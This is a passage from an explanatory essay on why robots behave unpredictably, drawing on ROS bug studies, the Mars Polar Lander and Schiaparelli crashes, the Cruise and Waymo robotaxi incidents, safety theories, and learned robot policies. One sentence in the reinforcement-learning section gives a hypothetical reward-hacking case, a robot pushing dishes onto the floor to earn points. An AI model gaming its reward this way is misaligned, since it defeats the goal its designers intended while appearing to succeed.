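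Chen and colleagues studied such problems in real software. They chose ten widely used ROS projects and collected 1,402 closed reports that the developers had labelled as bugs. They searched these for keywords such as "topic", "callback", "hardware" and "interact", and read the matches to confirm them. This left 364 interaction bugs. They studied a random third of these, 121, in detail.

The 364 are 26% of the 1,402, but the selection makes this a poor estimate of the true share, and probably too low. The search would have missed reports that describe an interaction in other words. Chen and colleagues also excluded reports without a clear description or an available fix, and bugs they could not fully understand. Interaction bugs may be especially common among those, because they are hard to diagnose. Canelas and colleagues add that issue trackers often describe bugs in single components instead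 of the difficulty of fitting components together.

The broad definition, however, raises the count. In one of the 121 bugs, a program calculated the robot's turning speed with the wrong sign. An engineer could have found that by checking one component, and a stricter definition would exclude it.

The share also varies widely between projects. The sample contains 33 bugs from Navigation2 and 23 from MoveIt2, which plans the movements of robot arms. Multiplying these counts by three gives a rough estimate of 60% of Navigation2's 164 closed bugs, but only 15% of MoveIt2's 455. Bug reports list only faults that somebody noticed and repaired, whereas testing Premise 1 requires the share of failures in service, which a robot's owner would have to record.

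Of the 121 bugs in the study, 83 involved interactions among ROS programs, 18 involved hardware and 20 involved the surroundings. The largest group of software bugs, 23, came from connecting nodes wrongly, for example by giving a channel different names in the sender and receiver. Another 17 came from misusing message formats, 12 from poor synchronization and 11 from misusing the scheduler that decides which routine runs next. Half of the hardware bugs came from mismanaged resources, such as a joint assigned to several controllers.

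Chen and colleagues could identify the effects of 86 bugs. Of these, 57 disrupted the execution of a task, 16 gave the robot a wrong picture of itself or its surroundings, nine affected planning and four affected whether the robot accepted a task. The most common single effect was a software crash, with 27 cases. Seven bugs prevented the robot from ending an action properly. They mention another Navigation2 bug in which a user's request to cancel a task crashed the control module, and the robot kept moving even after it hit an obstacle.

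Most of these bugs seem foreseeable, even though developers did not foresee them. Developers repaired 73 of the 121 with one of 22 recurring types of fix, such as correcting a name or adding a missing synchronization step. An experienced ROS engineer could therefore predict many of the kinds of bug a new robot will have, without knowing which nodes will have them.

### Mars Polar Lander

The Mars Polar Lander was a robot spacecraft that NASA lost on 3 December 1999 as it descended to the planet. A review board at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) reconstructed the probable cause in JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000). Each of the three legs carried a magnetic sensor that detected contact with the ground, so that the software could shut down the descent engines at touchdown. The sequence was probably this:

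1. The legs unfolded while the lander was still on its parachute. The jolt made the sensors produce a brief false signal.
2. The software was already reading the sensors, 100 times a second. It treated two positive readings in a row as a touchdown and stored the result.
3. At a height of about 40 metres, the software began to act on the stored result. It shut down the engines.
4. The lander fell the rest of the way.

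The Los Angeles Times article *Panel Faults NASA's Mars Missions* put the impact speed at about 50 miles per hour, or 22 metres per second. In Martian gravity of 3.7 metres per second squared, the fall would have lasted just over two seconds.

The engineers knew that unfolding the legs produced false signals. They required the software to ignore these signals, but the requirement did not describe them specifically, and the programmers did not account for them. A test of the unfolding legs did not reveal the problem because the sensors were wired incorrectly. The engineers corrected the wiring but did not repeat that part of the test.

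This is close to a pure interaction failure. The legs unfolded, the sensors responded to a jolt as such sensors normally do, and the software did what its programmers thought the requirement meant. The *Testimony Before the House Science Committee* published by SpaceNews calls the evidence for early shutdown compelling, but adds that no flight data confirm it and that other causes remain possible, including a landing site too rough for the lander and a collision with its own parachute.

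### The Cruise robotaxi

Cruise was a driverless-taxi company that belonged to General Motors. Its November 2023 recall report to the US road-safety regulator and the engineering firm Exponent's technical review for the company describe what one of its cars did in San Francisco on the night of 2 October 2023.

1. A car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane.
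2. The Cruise car braked hard, but it ran her over and came to a stop.
3. Its collision-detection software classified the impact as a collision from the side.
4. For that kind of collision, the designers had programmed the car to pull out of the traffic. It drove forward about 6 metres with the woman underneath and stopped again.

Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed their software to keep them stationary after a similar collision. Regulators revoked the company's permit, and Cruise eventually ceased operations, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026).

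Part of this was a component fault, because the software got the type of collision wrong. Exponent also found that the woman's legs were in view of one of the car's side cameras, but the software did not keep track of them. The rest of the failure came from how the parts interacted. Pulling over is sensible after a scrape along the side of the car, since a stationary car in a traffic lane is a hazard. The pull-over feature worked correctly, but it acted on the wrong collision type, and nothing in the design made it check whether someone was under the car.

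### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo described what its cars did in the blog post *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) and in a filing to California's utilities commission (2026). In the filing, Waymo explained that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car first sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it may proceed, and waits for the answer.

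The cars began to detect dark traffic lights at noon and had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 3 p.m. Waymo started to bring some of them back because its own depots had lost power. At about 5 p.m. confirmation requests rose far above normal, and the answers slowed. Some cars waited at dark intersections and added to the congestion. *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis* (Mass Transit, 2026) reported that at 5:46 p.m. the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive that one of its cars was blocking a fire engine. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

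Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and over 96% of these ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo points out that ordinary congestion caused some of the stops, so the figure does not measure how many cars waited for confirmation. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but it seems to have counted stops as cars. It also reported that staff or emergency workers had to remove cars in at least 63 instances. One ambulance lost 40 minutes, and Waymo cars blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had knocked out the traffic lights.

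The cars coped for five hours and then failed together. Queues often behave like this. Suppose there are ten remote workers and each needs 30 seconds per request (invented numbers). They can answer 20 requests a minute. At 18 requests a minute there is little waiting, but at 24 the queue grows by four cars a minute. After half an hour it contains 120 cars, and the newest will wait six minutes. An increase of a third in requests has caused a traffic jam, which may then grow by itself because waiting cars block others. Stanford CIS, the Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School, noted that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis, and that such a jam is hard to clear if the software treats each car as independent.

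None of this would have happened to a single car. Le Goues and colleagues write that moving from one robot to many creates a different kind of problem, even if all the robots are identical. Waymo's cars normally interacted little with each other, but they all depended on the same remote workers, and the power cut made them all send requests at once. Waymo says its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day. The roboticist Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the trouble did not look like a software failure in the cars and called it an "operational management failure".

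Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in these requests. A Waymo director told ABC7 News that the company can also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there don't need to ask for confirmation at dark traffic lights (*San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, 2026).

### Perrow and the inevitable accident

The sociologist Charles Perrow studied the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station and generalized from it in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He classified systems by how complex their interactions are and how tightly their processes are coupled. Complex interactions happen in unplanned or unexpected sequences that operators cannot immediately see or understand. Tightly coupled processes leave little time or slack to stop a disturbance from spreading. An assembly line is fairly tightly coupled but has simple,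 visible interactions. Interactions in a university are complex, but disturbances there rarely spread fast enough to cause a disaster.

Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable in systems with both properties, because small failures will eventually combine in a way nobody anticipated and spread before anyone understands them. He thought better management could not solve the problem. Complex interactions require operators on the spot who are free to improvise, whereas tight coupling requires central control and rehearsed responses, and an organization can't fully provide both. Extra safety devices may not help either, because each one adds more interactions.

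Even rare accidents become almost certain across enough machines and years. If each robot has a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident per year, independently of the others, a fleet of 1,000 has a 63% chance of at least one accident in a year (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) and a 99% chance in five years. The same is true of simple machines with the same accident rate, so Perrow's thesis that accidents are inevitable is interesting only if it means that no redesign can make them acceptably rare. He did believe this of some technologies, including nuclear power.

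The Mars Polar Lander had both of his properties. A sensor, a leg and a piece of software interacted in an unexpected way, and two seconds was too short for anyone on Earth to intervene. But the crash does not look inevitable, because engineers had anticipated the false signals, and one more line of code to clear the stored result at 40 metres would probably have prevented it.

The coupling in the other two cases was looser. The Cruise car had already stopped, and its designers could have made it wait until a person had looked through its cameras. At Waymo, five hours passed between when the first lights went dark and when requests surged, and almost another hour passed before the company suspended the service.

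The two robotaxi cases support Perrow's point about safety devices. Cruise's cars pulled over to get out of traffic, and Waymo's cars asked for confirmation to avoid entering an intersection wrongly, and both precautions contributed to the harm. A designer who removes one interaction may well create another. The obvious remedy for Cruise, to stay put and ask a human, is much the same as the behaviour that jammed San Francisco two years later.

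### Leveson and missing constraints

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has argued in papers from 2004 onwards and in her book *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that safety is a property of the whole system. Designers achieve it by enforcing constraints on what the components do together. In her account, an accident happens when the design or the organization fails to enforce one of these constraints. She also distinguishes safety from reliability, because a system can be unsafe even when every component always does what its specification requires. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander.

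In her theory, every controller, human or automatic, acts on a model of the process it controls. Many accidents happen because this model is wrong. The lander's software had recorded a touchdown while the lander was still 40 metres up. The Cruise car's software had recorded a side collision when a woman was under the car. The constraints that failed are easy to state. The engines must run until the legs touch the ground, and the car must not move while a person may be under it.

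Leveson's account also fits the power cut, which Perrow's does not explain well. The missing constraint was a limit on the number of cars waiting for an answer, based on how many the remote workers could handle. Waymo's operations staff were the controller, but they lacked the feedback to enforce this limit because the company added an alert for surges in requests only afterwards. This agrees with Koopman's view that it was a management failure.

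Leveson's theory is perhaps too easy to fit to past accidents, because an investigator can always name a constraint that would have prevented one. The theory helps with prediction only if people can find the constraints beforehand, and she developed a method of hazard analysis for that purpose. The lander's engineers knew the constraint on the engines but did not carry it through to the software. Waymo's constraint was harder to find because it concerned the fleet, and nobody would discover it by analysing a single car.

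If Leveson is right, the number of combinations matters less than it seems. Designers can have the software check the lander's height, or clear old readings, just before it acts, instead of listing every sequence that could switch off the engines too early. But somebody must still know which results are unacceptable and provide a reliable way to detect them.

### The high-reliability objection

In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organizations that ran complex and tightly coupled systems with remarkably few accidents. Their best-known example is the flight deck of an aircraft carrier. In routine work the crew followed the chain of command, but when the pace increased, decisions passed to whoever knew most about the problem, whatever their rank. Crews trained constantly, reported small mistakes and kept people and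 equipment in reserve. This directly challenges Perrow, because it suggests that an organization can switch between centralized and decentralized control.

The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two schools in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) by studying the US nuclear arsenal, which had a very good safety record. He found a history of dangerous near misses and concluded that the evidence favoured Perrow. The high-reliability researchers had chosen organizations already known for good records, so their work shows that such records are possible, but not that any organization can achieve one by copying their practices.

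Their objection hardly applies to the Mars Polar Lander or the Cruise car at the moment of the accident. No crew could take over the lander in its last two seconds, and the Cruise car moved off without waiting for anyone. A good organization could have helped only during design and testing. Carrier crews improve because they repeat the same operations many times a day and can learn from small mistakes, whereas the Mars Polar Lander attempted only one landing.

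Waymo is a better test because it had people available. Its filing describes incident managers on duty around the clock, with over 100 years of combined experience in public safety, and more than 100 specialists on call. Even so, the company kept taking passengers for most of an hour after the requests surged. According to SFCTA, city officials complained that Waymo once took almost an hour to respond to them. Members of the high-reliability school would reply that Waymo had the staff of a high-reliability organization but not the habit of acting on early signs of trouble, so the case does not refute their view.

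The changes Waymo made after the power cut should make the same jam less likely. In November 2026 the company paused its San Francisco service again after cars got stuck in flooded streets and blocked intersections (Engadget, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026). Six months earlier it had recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles because one had driven into a flooded road in San Antonio.

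## Parts that no one fully understands

Designers can add up the delays of four programs only if somebody knows each delay. Premise 2 of the argument is that neither the makers nor the users of a robot's components know them well enough. A component is opaque if its makers or users cannot explain its behaviour or derive it from what they know about the component. Neural networks, which get their behaviour from training, are the best-known example, but parts written or built by hand can be opaque too.

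When engineers say that no one understands a part, they may mean any of these:

- Scattered knowledge: no single person knows the whole part, but the members of the team know it between them.
- Supplier's knowledge: the company that made the part knows, but the integrators, who fit it into the robot, do not.
- Missing knowledge: nobody knows.

Scattered knowledge and missing knowledge need different remedies. A team can pool scattered knowledge by talking, and integrators can ask a supplier or pay for the answer. If no one has the knowledge, someone has to get it by running an experiment or learn it from an accident.

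### How each gap arises

When many people write one program, knowledge of it is spread among them. Lin and colleagues meant this when they wrote that no member of a modern team knows all of the team's code. This is the mildest gap in understanding, but it can grow. Suppose that understanding the restaurant robot's localization program takes six people, each of whom has a 15% chance of leaving the company in any year. The chance that all six are still there after three years is 0.85¹⁸, or about 5%. The program keeps running, so nobody may notice the loss. A newcomer can work out what the code does by reading it, but may never learn why a predecessor set a timeout to 0.3 seconds instead of 0.2.

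*A Study on Challenges of Testing Robotic Systems* (Afzal, Le Goues and colleagues, 2020), based on interviews with robotics practitioners, notes that many robots contain third-party components whose source code the integrators cannot fully see. One engineer had to write tests involving such a component without any documentation. Like an observer of Turing's Manchester program, the engineer could see the replies but not the rule that produced them. The same engineer described building a tool to inspect the messages of an unfamiliar network protocol before starting work on it. This is a sensible way to learn about a part, but it reveals only what the part does in the situations that happen to come up.

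Knowledge may be missing because the people who wrote the requirements took something for granted. For example, the restaurant robot should keep its battery at 40% or more. Whoever chose that figure probably had a new battery in mind. Once wear has reduced the battery's capacity by 30%, a reading of 40% corresponds to only 0.4 × 0.7 = 28% of the energy a new battery holds when full, and the robot may stop between the tables even though it meets its requirement. Lutz and Mikulski observe in *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems* that engineers of complicated or highly interactive systems keep discovering requirements after the systems are in use.

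Hardware can also behave differently as its surroundings change. Another engineer told Afzal and colleagues about a robot whose hardware misbehaved at −30 °C and produced unexpected sensor data, which could have led the software to make poor decisions. The robot's team had not anticipated this before it happened in the field. They may have overlooked a minimum temperature stated by the supplier, or nobody may have known how the sensors would behave because they had never been run that cold. New firmware, the software inside a device, can also change how the device behaves, so that the integrators' old measurements no longer describe it accurately.

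### Errors on Voyager and Galileo

Spacecraft provide some of the best records of such gaps. *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical, embedded systems* (Lutz, 1993) examines errors that engineers found in the software of two NASA spacecraft, Voyager and Galileo, during integration and system testing. According to a summary published under the same title in 2017, 87 of the errors on Voyager and 122 on Galileo were safety-related, meaning their effects could have been significant or catastrophic. Lutz traced each one to a defect in the program, the human mistake behind it and the weakness in the project that made the mistake likely.

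Functions that were present but behaved wrongly were the largest group, making up 52% (about 45) of the safety-related errors on Voyager and 47% (about 57) on Galileo. In the rest, programmers had left out a necessary operation, often a check that incoming data were reasonable, put a wrong value in a condition or limit, or made the software interact incorrectly with another component. Wrong values were especially dangerous, with a 73% chance of being safety-related. *The role of software in spacecraft accidents* (2017), a summary of work by Leveson, gives a later example, in which one wrong constant in a filter ruined a Titan IV rocket's mission to put a satellite into orbit.

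Most of the errors came from misunderstandings about interfaces or requirements. The interface faults came overwhelmingly from poor communication between teams, often between software developers and systems engineers, and seldom from within a team. Usually people had not adequately identified or understood the interface, largely because knowledge was scattered across teams. The other faults came mainly from a failure to recognize what the requirements were. In nearly half of these cases the requirement was missing altogether, which may mean that nobody had thought about the condition at all.

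Lutz's sample contains only errors that remained until late testing. Earlier checks had presumably removed many simple slips, so misunderstandings probably made up a smaller share of all the programmers' errors than of the sample. This hardly matters for Premise 2, since the errors missed by checks on single components are the ones that cause trouble later. More importantly, the engineers found these 209 errors before the software went into use, so their ignorance was not permanent.

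Later NASA reviews suggest the same. In an article published by NASA (2013), an engineer reported that most of 130 root causes came from inadequate understanding of a function or interface rather than from coding errors. The engineer added that software was once a subsystem with few interfaces but now touches virtually every part of a spacecraft. A 2023 NASA bulletin attributed 40% of 55 software incidents to missing code, including code for situations that nobody had anticipated. But "inadequate understanding" is a broad label that a reviewer who knows the outcome can apply to almost any mistake. Leveson also found that several reports on spacecraft accidents blamed the software without investigating its development, so the reasons for the inadequate understanding remain unknown.

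The gaps in engineers' understanding seem to recur. NASA (2026) compared software hazards across its programmes and found consistent causes. Engineers starting a new spacecraft can therefore predict much of what they are likely to misunderstand, though not which part of the spacecraft it will concern.

### The Schiaparelli landing

On 19 October 2016, Schiaparelli, a robotic lander of the European Space Agency (ESA), crashed on Mars. This account comes mostly from the report of the inquiry chaired by ESA's Inspector General, Tolker-Nielsen (2017), in *EXOMARS 2016*. An inertial measurement unit measured how fast the lander was rotating, and the software added up these rates over time to calculate which way the lander was pointing. A radar measured the distance to the ground along the lander's axis.

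1. The parachute opened at a height of 12 km and a speed of 1,730 km per hour, according to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation makes progress* (2016). The lander swung beneath it about 2.5 times a second, and briefly rotated faster than the inertial unit could measure.
2. The unit raised a saturation flag, a signal that the rate had passed its limit. While the flag was up, the software assumed a steady rotation at the limit, although the lander was really swinging back and forth. The calculated orientation ended up wrong by about 165 degrees, so that the lander appeared to be almost upside down.
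3. The swinging died away and the descent looked normal. After the radar came on, the software calculated the height by multiplying the radar distance by the cosine of the lander's angle from the vertical. The cosine of 165 degrees is −0.97, which turns a distance of 3.7 km into a height of −3.6 km.
4. The software compared the radar with the inertial unit and detected a mismatch for more than five seconds. It then used the radar anyway, as its designers had specified, because a landing without radar was impossible. They had considered that the radar might be wrong, but not the orientation.
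5. Since the calculated height was below the ground, the software released the parachute, fired the thrusters for three seconds and switched them off. The lander fell from about 3.7 km and hit the surface at about 150 metres per second.

No part seems to have broken. The inertial unit worked normally in tests after the crash, and the software did what its specification required. The specification contained a sign error, but this did not affect the outcome. The designers had misjudged how long the sensor's flag stayed up and how violently the lander would swing during its descent.

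They believed that the flag lasted 15 milliseconds. Nobody recorded its duration when the unit was delivered, or later tested how the unit behaved beyond its limit. The prime contractor, rather than the supplier, had written the simulation model of the unit. If the limit were 180 degrees per second (an invented figure), the software would add 2.7 degrees of false rotation in 15 milliseconds. Adding 165 degrees would take 0.92 seconds, about 60 times as long. The inquiry board thought the landing would probably have succeeded if the flag had lasted only 15 milliseconds.

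The designers underestimated the swing because their model left out how a parachute's open area pulsates at supersonic speeds. The board concluded that this effect alone could explain the high rotation rates. NASA's wind-tunnel tests and earlier flights had indicated that such motion was to be expected. When NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory simulated Schiaparelli's descent after the crash, many of its runs exceeded the sensor's limit. So people outside the project already had much of the knowledge. The board also calls the opening of a parachute very difficult to model. Nobody could have predicted the exact swing, but somebody with NASA's data would have expected one of roughly that size.

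The predictions made for the Schiaparelli lander come close to the blind forecast that would test Premise 2. Before the flight, the team predicted that the parachute would open at between 1.88 and 2.07 times the speed of sound, and it opened at about 2.05. They also correctly predicted that opening would take about a second. A fraction of a second later, the lander rotated much faster than they expected. The team could not have foreseen this from their correct parachute predictions, which depended on other parts of the model.

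The board adds that if the flag had been shorter, people would probably never have discovered the design's other weaknesses. A successful landing is therefore rather weak evidence that the designers understood their machine.

The inquiry also left a small puzzle unsolved. As the lander entered the atmosphere, its spin rose from 16 to 18 degrees per second and then fell to 12, which nobody had expected. The likely cause was thermal blankets breaking up unevenly, since something similar had apparently happened to one of NASA's Mars rovers. The board found no link with the crash and did not investigate further, so the cause is still unconfirmed.

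### Héder on opacity

Schiaparelli's designers could have closed their two important gaps with a test and some borrowed data. Héder (2020), in *The epistemic opacity of autonomous systems and the ethical consequences*, argues that other gaps will remain however careful the designers are. He defines opacity as a barrier to knowledge between engineers and their creation. Like Lin and colleagues, he points out that no single person can comprehend the whole system, even though people can in principle know every bit of its software. A human driver decides on the spot, but the designers of a driverless car must settle its decisions beforehand, when they can foresee only some of the situations it will meet. Héder calls this the "design-time knowledge gap".

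Héder's main argument is that each layer of a machine limits what the layer above can do without fully determining it. In an autonomous car, for example, the driving program runs on an operating system, which runs on computer hardware, which sits in the car. Héder illustrates the argument with a machine made of DNA that plays noughts and crosses. Its strategy is perfect, but the machine follows it only while the chemicals react properly. If they deteriorate, the machine may still give an answer, but no one can tell from the strategy alone whether that answer is right.

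He then imagines the same chemical machine on board a vehicle. It might steer into acidic surroundings that spoil its own chemistry. Similarly, an engineer's proof about a program holds only while the hardware works, and the program may take the hardware somewhere it doesn't work. The proof about the restaurant robot's speed limiter, for example, holds only if the processor carries out each instruction correctly, which it might not do if the robot parked beside an oven.

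Heat can change a robot's behaviour without breaking anything. Computers slow down to avoid overheating, so the same calculation takes longer on a hot day. If the restaurant robot's planner needs 400 milliseconds instead of 200, the robot travels another 16 cm before it reacts. Héder adds that designers usually let a cool computer do extra calculations, for example to recognize an object better, so they cannot know exactly how well the robot will interpret a scene. But he also says they can use a real-time operating system to guarantee certain answers within a fixed time. Designers then know the latest time those answers will arrive, though heat still makes the details unpredictable.

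In another of his examples, a company tests a bright yellow driverless car and then sells an otherwise identical grey one. The grey car has more accidents because pedestrians don't see it as easily. This thought experiment illustrates how a property can matter even though none of the engineers' documents mention it, but it is not evidence that paint has such an effect.

Héder's definition does not distinguish scattered knowledge, which a team can pool, from knowledge that no one has. He also moves rather quickly from saying that designers lack "full certainty" to saying that autonomous systems are "hopelessly opaque" on the drawing board. Schiaparelli's designers lacked certainty, but they predicted fairly accurately the speed at which its parachute would open. Héder's remedy is to test machines with people and find out which ones the users feel they can predict. That is worth doing, but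 a user may feel able to predict a robot and be wrong.

### Does anyone need to know the whole?

Many engineers would object that their profession has never required anyone to understand a whole machine. They work by abstraction, using each part through its interface and ignoring what is inside. A programmer can store a number without knowing how a memory chip works. When the US Naval Research Laboratory redesigned the flight software of the A-7 aircraft, it used abstract interfaces to make the software easier to adapt to hardware changes, according to a paper abstract in Embedded Artistry's *Software Systems Engineering programmes a capability approach*. They would argue that no one needs to understand the whole machine if its makers specify each interface fully.

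The supplier of each component can specify an assumption A and a guarantee G, and promise that G is true whenever A is true. For a laser scanner, A might be that the temperature is between 0 and 40 °C, and G that each distance measurement is correct to within 3 cm and arrives within 50 milliseconds. The designers can then derive the robot's behaviour from the guarantees alone, as long as the promises are true, the other parts and the surroundings keep every A true, and the guarantees cover every property the result depends on.

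These conditions often hold well enough. The designers in the earlier example could calculate how far the restaurant robot travels before reacting without knowing how any of the four programs worked internally. An engineer told Afzal and colleagues that you can strictly define the range of inputs in ordinary software, but a robot must cope with the noise and variety of the physical world. Abstraction is therefore safest where one program receives data only from another, and riskiest at the sensors and motors.

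The objection fails when G omits a property that matters. Suppose a firmware update makes the restaurant robot's camera average its last five images to reduce noise. The camera still sends 30 images a second in the same format, as guaranteed, but the average shows the scene as it was two images earlier, about 67 milliseconds ago. The robot moves 5 cm in that time. If G doesn't limit the age of the data, the supplier has still met it, yet the robot now stops 5 cm further on. The frozen sensors are a poor counterexample to the objection, at least if the supplier stated a temperature range, because A was then false and a designer could have seen the danger by comparing A with the weather forecast.

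A good checklist can reveal such omissions. In *Checklist for Safety Critical Systems*, Jaffe, Leveson and colleagues ask whether the designers have specified how the software should respond to out-of-range values for every input, and how it should respond when an expected input does not arrive. A robot with 20 components, each with five inputs, would require 200 answers, which a team can write. The question about out-of-range values would have directed Schiaparelli's designers to the saturated sensor, although they would still have had to measure how long the flag lasted.

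No checklist can guarantee that a specification is complete, however. A part has too many properties to list, including its colour, its heat and the vibration it causes. The specification needs to include the ones that affect the rest of the robot, but the supplier usually doesn't know which those are, and the integrators don't know the part's unlisted properties. To notice that a property matters, somebody must know a fair amount about both the part and the rest of the robot, which abstraction was supposed to make unnecessary. The problem is larger for a new robot in a new kind of place than for a part that thousands of products already use in similar ways, because earlier users of such a part have probably come across the properties that matter.

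Lutz advised dividing up responsibility for the parts "without modularizing communication" about the system. Designers can also protect a robot against properties they don't know about. After Schiaparelli crashed, its inquiry board recommended simple software checks, such as that the height cannot be negative or drop from 3.7 km to below zero in one second. A programmer could write both checks without knowing anything about the saturation flag. The board believed that, with a suitable backup mode, the equipment on board could potentially have landed Schiaparelli even after the software miscalculated its orientation.

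## Components that learn their behaviour

Schiaparelli's software could have checked the height because the height was a single labelled number in the program. A component that learns its behaviour from training may contain no such number. Robots have long used trained components to recognize objects, and some now also use them to decide how to move. A robot's policy is the rule that turns what it senses into what it does next. For picking up a glass, engineers could write the restaurant robot's policy line by line or have the robot learn it.

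### How a robot learns a policy

In imitation learning, the robot learns from demonstrations. Suppose a person steers the restaurant robot's arm by remote control to pick up a glass 200 times, taking 15 seconds each time. If the robot records a camera image and the arm's movement ten times a second, it collects 30,000 pairs of image and movement. The policy is a neural network, which is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. A training program feeds an image into the network, compares the output with the movement the person made, and changes the weights slightly to reduce the difference. It repeats this until the differences are small.

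In reinforcement learning, the robot learns by trial and error. The designers write a formula that scores results, and the training program makes the movements that led to high scores more likely. The designers can expect the trained policy to score well in situations like those in training, but they have not specified how. If the formula gives a point for every dish no longer on the table, the robot may learn to push dishes onto the floor. Developers often combine the two methods. Physical Intelligence, an American start-up, announced in November 2025 that it had used reinforcement learning to make its general-purpose policies faster and more successful on real tasks.

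Those policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), networks that take camera images and an instruction in words and return motor commands. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* describes Physical Intelligence's 2026 model, π0.7, which joins a language model with four billion weights to a smaller network, with 860 million, that generates the motions. Told to "pick up the glass next to the plate", such a model uses no code written specifically for glasses. It converts the words and images into long lists of numbers, and then converts these into a short sequence of movements. The robot makes the movements, takes new images and runs the calculation again.

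### Knowing every weight

The makers of a VLA can print out every weight, and they can calculate what the network will do with any given image and instruction by running it. Like Turing with the Manchester program, they have access to the program itself, which the observer at the other end did not. But they cannot work out from the weights how the robot will behave in a restaurant whose images they do not have.

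One reason is that the demonstrations may not determine the behaviour. Suppose a tiny policy calculates how strongly to reach towards a spot as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ is 1 if something shaped like a glass stands there and 0 otherwise, and x₂ is 1 if the glass usually stands there and 0 otherwise. In every demonstration the glass stood in its usual place, so x₁ and x₂ were always equal, and any two weights that add up to 1 fit the data perfectly. With w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0, the robot reaches for the glass wherever it is, but with w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1, it reaches for the usual place even if the glass is gone. Both policies perform perfectly in any test that leaves the glass in its usual place.

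An engineer can tell these two policies apart by looking at the two weights. When a policy has 4.86 billion weights, the practical way to find out how it behaves is to move the glass and watch. In the terms of the last section, this knowledge is missing rather than scattered. The paper on π0.7 (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) has 87 authors, but even if they pooled what they know, they would not know what most of the weights do.

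Learned components also weaken the argument that engineers only need to know each part's interface. A laser scanner's supplier can state the temperatures at which it works, but nobody knows how to describe the set of images on which a learned policy works. Bencomo, Cabot and colleagues (2024) note that learned components often work as black boxes, which they call "the opposite of composable abstractions". Safety assurance methods that rely on abstraction therefore do not apply directly to these components, though designers can still limit the commands that reach the motors.

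### If we could predict it, would we program it?

Lin and colleagues also think that nobody can predict with reasonable certainty what a robot will learn, because if we could, "we would simply program the robot in the first place".

The argument is valid, but its premise confuses predicting a behaviour with being able to specify it. A parent can predict that a child will learn to ride a bicycle without being able to write down the movements that keep it upright. The engineer of Ronald and Sipper's imaginary rubbish-clearing robot could predict how much it would clear, but could not have programmed its strange paths. People also sometimes train robots they could have programmed. A restaurant robot might learn how busy each table is on a Friday by averaging past orders. The manager could calculate these averages and enter them by hand, but letting the robot do it is less work.

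Some researchers are trying to predict the success rates of learned policies, which nobody could write by hand. *SC3-Eval* (2026) describes tests of seven versions of π0.5, an earlier model from Physical Intelligence, on clearing a table. The researchers ran each version from 36 or 37 starting arrangements, once on the real robot and once in a video model that generates what the cameras would see. Three versions did a reversed task, in which the objects' destinations were swapped. If the two success rates agree well enough, developers could use the video model to estimate a policy's success rate before running it on the robot.

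Lin and colleagues are nearly right about exact motion, however. Anyone who could predict the policy's command for every possible image could write those predictions down as a program, which would itself be a complete policy. (Yampolskiy's proof about superintelligent systems uses a similar idea.) The argument therefore holds for exact motion, the most detailed of the four things one might predict, but not for the other three.

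Lin and colleagues make a better point in the same passage, which is that robots need to learn because designers cannot foresee every situation. If designers cannot list the situations a robot will meet, they can neither program a response to each one nor predict what a trained robot will do in it. The robot may handle some unforeseen situations very well, but its designers will have trouble saying beforehand which ones. This seems to have happened with π0.7. According to OODA Loop's summary of a press report, the company's own researchers were surprised that the model could do tasks outside its training. A start-up has reasons to advertise such a surprise, but it is at least consistent with the argument.

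### How mistakes lead to more mistakes

A learned policy is most reliable in situations similar to its training. Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a learned component was trained on and those it encounters in use. The restaurant may cause it by changing the tablecloths, or a guest may cause it by knocking the camera. The robot can also cause it through its own movements. If the arm drifts 1 cm to the left of the path that people demonstrated, the camera has a view that was in no demonstration. The next movement is therefore less reliable, and the arm may drift further. Roboticists call this compounding error.

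Long tasks are hard even when one mistake doesn't make others more likely. If a task has 1,000 steps, each step succeeds 99.9% of the time independently of the others, and one failure ruins the task, the robot has a 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance of completing it. For a 90% chance, no more than about one step in 9,500 could fail. Real steps are not independent. The actual chance of success can be higher than 37% because feedback lets the robot correct some of its mistakes, or lower because mistakes make further mistakes more likely.

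Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that the harm from compounding can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose that in the situations a demonstrator gets into, the policy chooses a different action with probability ε at each step. The chance that it makes its first mistake at step t is then at most ε. After that mistake the robot may be somewhere that no demonstration covered, and in the worst case it goes wrong at all the remaining steps. Over T steps, the expected number of wrong steps is at most

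ε(T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2

This sum is never more than T²ε, which is how *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) states the bound. If ε is 0.001, the sum is 1.3 wrong steps for a 50-step task and 5.1 for a 100-step task, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the worst case. Errors do grow this fast in some problems, but the bound does not imply that they will in a typical robot task.

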